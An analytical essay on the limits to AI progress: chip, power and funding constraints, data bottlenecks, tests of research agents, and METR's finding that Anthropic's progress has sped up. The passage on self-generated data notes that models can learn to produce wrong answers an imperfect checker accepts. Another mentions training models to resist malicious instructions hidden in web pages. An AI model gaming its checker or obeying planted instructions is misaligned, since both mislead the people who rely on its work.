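Training runs have grown much faster than the supply of chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world had AI chips equal to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. Grok 4's training run would have occupied about 1% of them for three months, assuming they ran at 40% of their top speed, which is typical in training. Runs are growing 5-fold a year and the stock of chips 2.5-fold, so that share doubles every year, and a single run would need a tenth of the world's AI chips by about 2029.

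For a while, the leading companies can take chips from other users, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

The supply of new chips is growing more slowly than it did. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips arrive in volume. Supply can still rise sharply, as it did when the total computing power of the Google AI chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

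Memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. It made up nearly two thirds of component costs by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need, and a new memory factory takes years to build. The high share may reflect scarcity, but designers may also be putting more memory on each chip.

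Designers have good reason to do that, because running AI agents depends heavily on fast memory. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. So even new hardware is making AI labour more plentiful relative to compute for experiments, which will make the value of σ matter more.

Growth in AI computing takes a lot of electricity, but the supply of electricity has not yet stopped it. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, by Epoch AI's estimate. In September 2024, the largest data centre by Epoch AI's count, xAI's Colossus 1, had computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips. Builders have since raised that record at least sevenfold. Computing power at the largest site has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, and electricity use 2.3-fold. More efficient chips therefore account for only a 1.4-fold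 yearly gain, and the rest comes from using more power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar pattern in earlier years, with performance doubling every nine months as builders used both more chips and better ones.

If the largest site kept doubling its power every ten months, it would need about 30 gigawatts by 2030, roughly what all the world's AI chips draw now. Companies would have to spread training over several sites long before that. Builders can turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years, but power plants and transmission lines often take longer.

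Local opposition adds to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. American investment in AI infrastructure now exceeds $400 billion a year, so the cancellations have slowed the expansion but not stopped it.

### Moore's law and the cost of growth

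Moore's law once made computing cheaper without requiring more chips, but it has slowed sharply. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, says its newest generation of chips fits about 15% more circuitry into the same area than the generation of two years earlier, whereas Moore's law would have meant a doubling.

AI chips have kept improving faster than this, partly because designers switched from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones. Each switch roughly doubled the number of operations per second. A number needs at least one bit, so designers can halve the size only twice more. Chips are still far from the ultimate physical limits, but designers are running out of easy ways to get closer to them.

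Further growth therefore depends increasingly on buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%. If a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year and new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold annually, spending must grow about 1.8-fold a year and would reach 14% of GDP by early 2030. By comparison, all private investment in the United States, including housing and factories, is about 18% of GDP.

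This is the main argument that compute growth will slow around 2030. An online comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, dates the slowdown to between 2029 and 2031. By then a leading company would have about 5 gigawatts of chips for training, costing at least $50 billion a year, and would spend the same amount on running its models. After that, its training compute would grow not much faster than chips get cheaper.

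Anthropic's spending is already close to $40 billion a year and, at its present growth rate, would pass the comment's figure of $100 billion in about eight months. Either growth will slow well before 2029 or companies can afford more than the comment assumes.

Investors will have to supply much of the money. In June, Epoch AI expected capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. In August, it concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

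Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more compute, which produces more capable AI. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and Anthropic's has grown faster. But the industry will "run out of GDP", as one economist put it, if AI doesn't raise productivity in the wider economy quickly enough for customers to keep spending more.

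Epoch AI's most recent full assessment dates from September 2025. *What will AI look like in 2030?* argues that scaling is likely to continue through 2030 but will require unprecedented infrastructure. Google DeepMind, which would benefit from that conclusion, commissioned the work, but the views are the researchers' own. According to the full report, *AI in 2030*, the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown are a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. The report's forecast is compatible with a sharp slowdown soon after 2030.

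### What each shortage could stop

A software-driven explosion uses existing chips, so most supply limits affect it only by determining how many chips a company has at the start. A hardware-driven explosion needs the whole chain of chip factories, power plants and investors.

| Limit | Software-driven explosion | Hardware-driven explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Stops it if labour can't replace experiments and useful experiments must match the scale of the largest runs | Doesn't stop it, because new chips allow more experiments |
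| Chip and memory factories | No effect | Delay it by years |
| Electricity | No effect if existing sites keep their supply | Delays it while companies build power plants and connections |
| Money | No effect if the company can keep its chips running | Stops it unless AI's earnings grow about as fast as its costs |
| Slowing of Moore's law | No effect | Weakens the loop that relies on better chips, but not the one that relies on more chips |
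| Slower growth in compute around 2030 | Doesn't stop it, but leaves fewer chips for an explosion that starts later | Postpones it until AI makes chips and power much cheaper to produce |

No single limit in the table stops both kinds of explosion, but two together could. If AI researchers can't progress without more experiments, and nobody can pay for the chips to run them, AI will improve only as fast as the supply of compute allows.

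Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled that situation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assumed that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, which rules out a software-driven explosion. Under this assumption, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, task length doubles every fourteen months instead of every seven. They tested part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which applies the same methods at several sizes. Task length rose fairly steadily with training compute across about four orders of magnitude.

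Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person a month, with a 50% success rate, in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

These dates already look too late. The model uses the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, but since 2023 task length has doubled about every 131 days, even though the growth in new computing capacity has slowed. Something other than the total supply of compute must have sped up progress, most likely training models to reason at length. Companies may not be able to repeat that gain.

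## Whether data runs out and some research work resists automation

Companies used to train models almost entirely on text that people wrote, and researchers had begun to calculate when that text would run out. To train models to reason at length, companies now also use the model's own attempts at problems, sorted by whether the answers are right.

### The supply of human text

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that language models would use up the world's high-quality text before 2026. Two years later they pushed the date back, because filtered web pages had turned out to be about as useful as books and articles, and models could benefit from training on the same text several times. They estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected companies to exhaust it between 2026 and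 2032.

A short calculation gives a similar date. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and D is the number of tokens. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that a fixed amount of compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, training takes 0.3 × D² operations. For 300 trillion tokens, that is 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, 54 times as many as in Grok 4's training run. If compute grows fivefold a year, training runs would reach that size about two and a half years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, or early in 2028. Companies may need 300 trillion tokens sooner, because they often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run.

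This limit matters more to hardware-driven growth than to a software-driven explosion. Companies need more text because their training runs keep getting larger. If a company's stock of chips stays fixed, its runs can stay the same size. By the same rule, a run as large as Grok 4's needs only about 41 trillion tokens. A software-driven explosion would more urgently need data from which models can learn to do research, which ordinary web text contains little of.

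### Data that models make for themselves

A model can write thousands of mathematics problems and attempt each one many times. A program checks the answers, and the model's developer trains it on the successful attempts. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article in the online AI publication Transformer, explains that this works because checking such an answer is easier than finding it.

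In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that training a language model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers can greatly improve it, even without any worked solutions by people. The model's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

Training a model on its own unchecked output can make it worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when they trained each generation of a language model on text from the generation before, the models first lost unusual material and eventually wrote nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that they could avoid this collapse by adding the artificial text to the human text instead of replacing it. That prevents decline but doesn't explain how a model could become better than its source. A checker can make this possible because it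 adds information the model lacked about which of its attempts were right.

The checker has to be accurate. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts and makes 10,000 attempts. A perfect checker would keep only the 100 correct answers, but one that also accepts 5% of the wrong answers would keep another 495, so about five out of six examples the model learns from would be wrong. Training by trial and error can make this worse, because the model also learns to produce the kinds of wrong answers the checker accepts.

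Companies now apply the method to whole tasks as well as single answers. They build virtual environments, which Transformer compares to video games, where a model takes many actions and earns points for good outcomes. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours. According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and some people guess that the companies use about 20% of their compute to generate more data.

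### Answers that are slow, costly or disputed

Naam calls a field highly verifiable if machines can produce unlimited training examples, check them almost perfectly, and do both in software without waiting for people or the physical world. Chess, Go, formal proofs and parts of programming meet this description, but working out what a customer wants from a program doesn't.

Some AI research produces results that can be checked automatically. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

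Other research tasks give results too slowly for a model to get much practice. A model can get 86,400 results a day from programs that take one second each to test, but only four a year from training runs that take three months each. A company can run several at once, but each still takes three months, and no company can afford thousands of large training runs as practice.

Experts can also disagree about the answer. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees independently review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the acceptance decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). A model trained on such decisions would learn partly from random outcomes.

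### When the data does not exist yet

People learn from far fewer examples than AI does. A 13-year-old has heard or read at most about 100 million words, whereas Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, more than 200,000 times as much. Children who are born blind learn to reason too, which counts against the objection LeCun would make, that children also learn through their eyes.

Tom Davidson told Transformer that he expects AI researchers to close this gap in sample efficiency quickly, because human learning proves that better methods exist. He thinks a system that could quickly learn law, drug discovery and Pokémon games would probably have found a general way of learning. It would then need only a little data from people or the physical world to confirm that the method works there too. He also expects companies to find ways to get any data they still lack.

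Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, told Transformer that the need for data would slow an intelligence explosion from the start, because AI research depends on skills that come from experience. Researchers have to design experiments, coordinate dozens of projects and run computing clusters the size of small cities. They never write down much of what they know about this work, and some of the necessary knowledge depends on studies that nobody has done, so even an AI that learned more efficiently would lack records to learn from.

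Companies could create the records, but Reed thinks it would take a long time. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, described their work aloud and helped the AI when it got stuck, Reed suspects that the AI's developers would need months of recordings before they could begin. He also suspects that their first attempt would fail and that they would then have to learn how to use this kind of data. Such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

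Peter McIntyre sees a similar shortage at his company, Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for leading AI companies. Some of these environments teach models to resist malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document. Building them takes people who are very good at such attacks, and he says the number available to hire is limited. He warns that companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop".

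Reed's example fits chipmaking better than software development. AI researchers already do most of their work on computers, so their employers have records of their code, discussions and experimental results, including failed experiments. These records leave out much of the reasoning behind the researchers' choices, but they give a company far more to start with than a chip factory has. McIntyre's evidence is more direct, though it comes from one supplier. If Reed is right about the delay, a lack of data would be a show-stopper for an intelligence explosion that takes less than a year, but an engineering challenge for a slower one.

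### Experiments at their own speed

Outside software, some results can't arrive faster than the process under study. *E. coli* bacteria take about 20 minutes to divide, an advanced chip takes roughly three months to make, and a study of whether a drug makes mice live longer takes two or three years. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster than a person would wait just as long for each result.

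A more intelligent researcher might need fewer experiments, or replace some of them with calculations. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes each, while finding a single shape in a laboratory often took months or years. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 shapes that biologists had worked out over five decades. A calculation can replace an experiment only where a reliable theory or earlier experiments cover similar cases.

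Skeptics quoted by Transformer see this as circular, because a model would already have to understand the physical world well to invent realistic practice data about it. Patel suspected that models would need huge numbers of demonstrations by human experts in every field, but AI's results in mathematics changed his mind.

This obstacle affects the chip loops but mostly not the software loop, whose experiments run on computers. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin inside a company's data centre and still take years to reach medicine or manufacturing.

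### The slowest step

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors can speed up a program only so far, because some of its steps have to wait for others. The same arithmetic applies to research. If a share *h* of the original working time stays at its old speed and everything else goes *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Even if machines finish their part instantly, the human part takes as long as before, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*h*. This gives Thorstad's tenfold limit when *h* is a tenth.

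| Share of the work that stays at human speed | Machines 10 times faster | Machines 100 times faster | Machines infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the slowest step once Claude was producing so much code. The company now has a copy of Claude check every proposed change before it is merged. After testing this reviewer on old code, Anthropic estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai.

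The limit of ten in this example may not last. If the human share halves every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the limit doubles each time, from 10 to 20 to 40. Progress could keep accelerating even if people never stopped doing some of the work. If the share fell to 1% and stayed there, research would become at most a hundred times faster and then stop accelerating.

Amdahl's formula also assumes that nothing can replace the slow work. If a company can partly make up for scarce human judgment by trying more ideas, the limit on the speedup is higher, as in Tadepalli's model. Either way, AI can greatly speed up research while people still do part of it. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility.

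### Research without an answer key

Most tests of AI research use a score that a program can calculate, so they leave out the work that is hardest to score. Kirgis, Narayanan and colleagues designed "shadow evaluations" to test that work. They give an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, so the agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training. The agent investigates the question and writes its own paper, which the original researchers grade as they would a conference submission.

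In July 2026 the team reported on two such tests, based on papers submitted to that year's NeurIPS. One paper, involving the UK AI Security Institute, studies the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, involving the University of Toronto, looks for a way to detect when tables of data have changed so much that a model trained on such tables may no longer be reliable.

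The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for renting chips, and full web access. They had five days, and the team added a sixth.

| | Personas | Changes in data |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Share of the $3,000 used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| Early exploration | Chose a method after 5 hours, having planned 42 | Rejected six approaches within 14 hours |
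| References in the agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References in the human paper | 52 | 69 |

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Before the tests, nine of the eleven of the team's collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents also began with sensible ideas, which both reviewers found similar to their own early ones. But they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave them up when the first results were disappointing, and moved on to safer ideas. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The other agent tried a few signals for detecting changed data and concluded that no such signal could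 work, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called a huge leap.

The agents didn't change course when criticized. The team had given them AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. That reviewer found many of the faults that the human experts later identified, but it listed serious ones alongside trivial ones. The agents responded by adding qualifications to their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, though both had the tools and money to do so, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline. They also forgot instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

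Two papers make a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the team publicly doubt that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected the design. NeurIPS also rejects about three quarters of submissions, so a rejection by itself is weak evidence. The reasons for the rejections and the unused money are more informative, and the unused money makes it hard to blame a lack of resources.

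OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, failed in much the same way on the question about changing data. It chose more realistic data but spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic has limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

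AI-written papers have done better with ordinary reviewers. In 2025, one of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold, and a leading conference on language technology accepted a paper by a system called Zochi, though people had helped prepare the paper. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models, in which agents closed 97% of the gap, is a more informative contrast with the shadow evaluations. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents could always see whether a change had helped, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to judge that for themselves.

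### What the companies' records show

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that people can give well-defined research tasks, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the models completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

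Naam's figure of 15 minutes, for tasks that the models complete unaided 80% of the time, comes from the same records. He compares it with what general tests would predict, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five more points on the ECI double the length of the tasks a model can complete on METR's tests. That gives about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol at the same success rate, 16 times as long as in OpenAI's records. *AI 2027* had forecast about 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times as long as the 15 minutes in those records.

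The gap probably reflects the working arrangements as well as the difficulty of the research. METR gives a model a complete task and does not intervene. A researcher at OpenAI may type a vague request and step in early to save time, even if the model would have recovered by itself. OpenAI also reports that success rates generally rose between January and July, while Naam sees no clear rise in the length of tasks that models complete unaided. Both findings can be right because OpenAI's successes include tasks where people helped. The models may have become better at finishing work with guidance while still needing nearly as much of it.

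OpenAI also sorted its agents' work using a classification from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. The agents did more in every category in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what they wrote. This measure understates the importance of planning, which takes fewer words than programming, but the small share is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people set the direction.

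Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the same classification. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it can do most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

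Anthropic based the index on its own work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. An error in how a model judges AI's contribution could therefore affect the whole index. Reuters reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) that the company plans to publish such measures regularly. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that it also plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor important ones.

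Even with perfect ratings, the rise to 26% might exaggerate how much Claude improved. If Claude was close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have been enough for it to start leading a lot of them. The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% refers to working time, people no longer spend any time on those tasks, and everything else goes at its old pace, then by Amdahl's law research would be only about 35% faster. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise.

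### A lasting barrier or a lag

There is much less evidence about whether AI can choose good research questions than about how well it pursues the ones it is given. Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents pursue a question chosen by people, and in OpenAI's records, too, people mostly chose what to work on. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment when it chooses goals, and describes research taste as a human advantage "for now".

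For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed a year later agreed. They were right about the order, but that doesn't show whether coming up with ideas will take two more years to automate or fifty.

Anthropic suggests that taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, like explaining why a joke is funny. Its test of choosing the next step at difficult moments in research offers some support, since its models improved within six months, though mainly at moments where people had chosen badly. Success rates on everyday work have risen faster. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's most open-ended programming tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. But many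 of these tasks are open-ended only at the beginning. In one, Claude was not told how to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, but everyone could see when the crashes stopped.

The shadow evaluations also contain some evidence for a lag. In pilot runs where Opus 4.8 didn't reason at length before acting, its literature reviews and writing were much worse, so at least part of research quality depends on the amount of reasoning, which companies know how to increase. But when the team asked Claude Fable 5, a newer model, to improve the agents' instructions and tools after the pilots, it repeated the old mistakes, making sweeping changes based on a single run.

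The best reason to expect a lasting barrier is that feedback is scarce. A researcher may learn only after months whether a direction was worth pursuing, and colleagues may still disagree. In Anthropic's scenario of a stalled trend, such a barrier is possible, and getting past it would take a new idea, such as a successor to the transformer.

Two developments could ease the shortage. First, AI reviewers might become good enough to serve as the checker. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations correctly rejected bad papers, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that they may reject everything. Researchers could test this by giving the same reviewers the original human papers. Second, companies could produce the missing experience in bulk. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. If each completed one small project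 a week, they would produce about 1.5 million a year, with a record of which choices worked. Those projects would need compute, though, and judgment learned on small projects might not carry over to large ones.

For AI research, a lag therefore seems more likely than a lasting barrier, because a company can eventually measure whether an idea has made its models better. The evidence doesn't show how long the lag will be. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their tests on more papers with newer models. If the grades rise from "reject" to "accept" over the next few model generations, models are taking over the part of research that has been hardest to automate. Amdahl's limit will hold for longer than the companies expect if the engineering keeps improving but the grades stay at 1 and 2.

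## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's research without better models arriving any sooner, if the slowest steps still depended on people. METR tried to measure the speed of progress directly by examining Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its conclusions on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on well-specified tasks (those that a program or a language model can grade), the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

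### METR's study of Anthropic

METR saw more of Anthropic's data than any outsider had before. Its list of what it received, which Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains and runs its models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. The reporters Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

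METR's main findings were:

- Scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Judging by all the evidence, the speed-up was about twofold, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.
- Faster growth in training compute was not the cause.
- About 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. METR called this figure very uncertain.
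- METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

The second and fourth findings together give a rough estimate of how much AI speeds up progress. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, a company moving at twice its old pace would still move at 1.2 times that pace without AI, so AI speeds up its progress by a factor of about 1.7. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, with the same 80% share, this factor runs from about 1.2 to 2.1.

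Readers can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

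### Reading the scores

AECI, like the public index it copies, relies on item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, so the index can keep rising after models have solved the older tests. Anthropic's version includes benchmarks that nobody outside can see, as Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, notes, so nobody outside can fully reproduce it.

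As a rule of thumb, the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles with every five points gained. If a company's models gained 15 points a year, that length would grow eightfold annually. If they gained points 1.9 times as fast, it would grow about 52-fold annually, provided a point on Anthropic's scale is worth the same as one on the public scale.

Toby Ord thinks the scores support a smaller speed-up. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump leaves progress only about 1.4 times as fast, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Zvi agrees that, from the released models alone, one could argue for a single step at Mythos with no change in pace before or after it, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. METR had scores for three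 of them, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Three models from four months are weak evidence for a lasting change in pace, and Ord's 1.4 falls within METR's range for the true speed-up.

METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks and without certain models, and nearly every version gave a roughly twofold speed-up. Those checks make an arithmetical fluke unlikely, but they can't show whether work that is hard to grade has sped up too. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR had not relied mainly on the scores, which were just the part of the analysis that Anthropic left in.

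### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR reached its 80% figure partly by eliminating other explanations. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, and it thought that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, since the scores began rising faster in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found very promising directions only because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

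Arguing by elimination works only if the list of possible causes is complete, and Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning on this point. AI's role in the early months is especially doubtful. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", and that it had interviewed the people involved to make sure. METR's account allows for this, since METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. If so, AI did not cause most of the bend in the graph, which is the most visible part of the evidence.

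Anthropic may also have been catching up. Naam compared Mythos with other companies' models in April and found that Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them, with no acceleration in the field as a whole. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disputed that the comparison meant much. METR accepts that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look faster than it is. METR also suggests that Anthropic's models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of an explosion gave such uncertain results, used public data to check the objection. He expected to cast doubt on METR's finding but was convinced by it.

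According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Garicano and Imas find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. Spending on agents makes the effects of higher spending and AI use hard to separate, because a company that pays for ten times as many agents is also using more AI.

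### The public trend

If AI were making research 1.7 times as fast at every leading company, the best public models should by now be improving faster too, but they hardly are. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the highest score on its public index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the highest score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. At 1.9 times the trend, it would have risen almost 27 points a year.

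The industry-wide record doesn't move while one company catches up with another, so a steady public trend is compatible with a real acceleration at Anthropic. The public trend also leaves out unreleased models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that the acceleration shows only when those models are counted. If he is right, the public index should rise faster once they, or equally good models, are released. If it stays near 15 points a year through 2027, the catching-up explanation will look much stronger.

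Epoch AI's figures also show an earlier speed-up of nearly the same size, with the best score growing about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That speed-up came at about the time companies started training models to reason at length. Anthropic did not release its first coding agent until February 2025, so AI can't have done much of the research behind the earlier speed-up.

Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up rose through the autumn. Its August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document Anthropic published with the model in September, gave a factor of at least 1.5, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models.

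| Source of the estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's estimate |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | AECI, without the newest internal models |
| METR | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | AECI, with unreleased models |
| METR | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | Judgement from all the evidence |
| Ord | About 1.4 | AECI, allowing for the size of Mythos |
| Public ECI | About 1.1 | Best public model of any company, August 2025 to September 2026, against the trend |

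The difference between "less than 2" and 2 matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have much stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and the company has since said so in a filing for its stock-market listing, citing its present pace and what it expects from its next models. If only the part of the speed-up that AI causes should count, METR's central figures put Anthropic somewhat below the threshold in October.

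### What staff report about their own speed

Employees' impressions suggest a far larger effect. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, and three times the estimate for Mythos Preview. METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR had already criticized an earlier staff survey for its sample size, the wording and framing of its questions, and the assumption that people can judge such things accurately.

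METR had good reason for that last doubt. In 2025 it ran a randomized trial in which experienced programmers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. That trial used older models, and similar trials have since become hard to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes a second attempt, in which many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and some held back the tasks where they expected it to help most, so a trial would miss much of the benefit.

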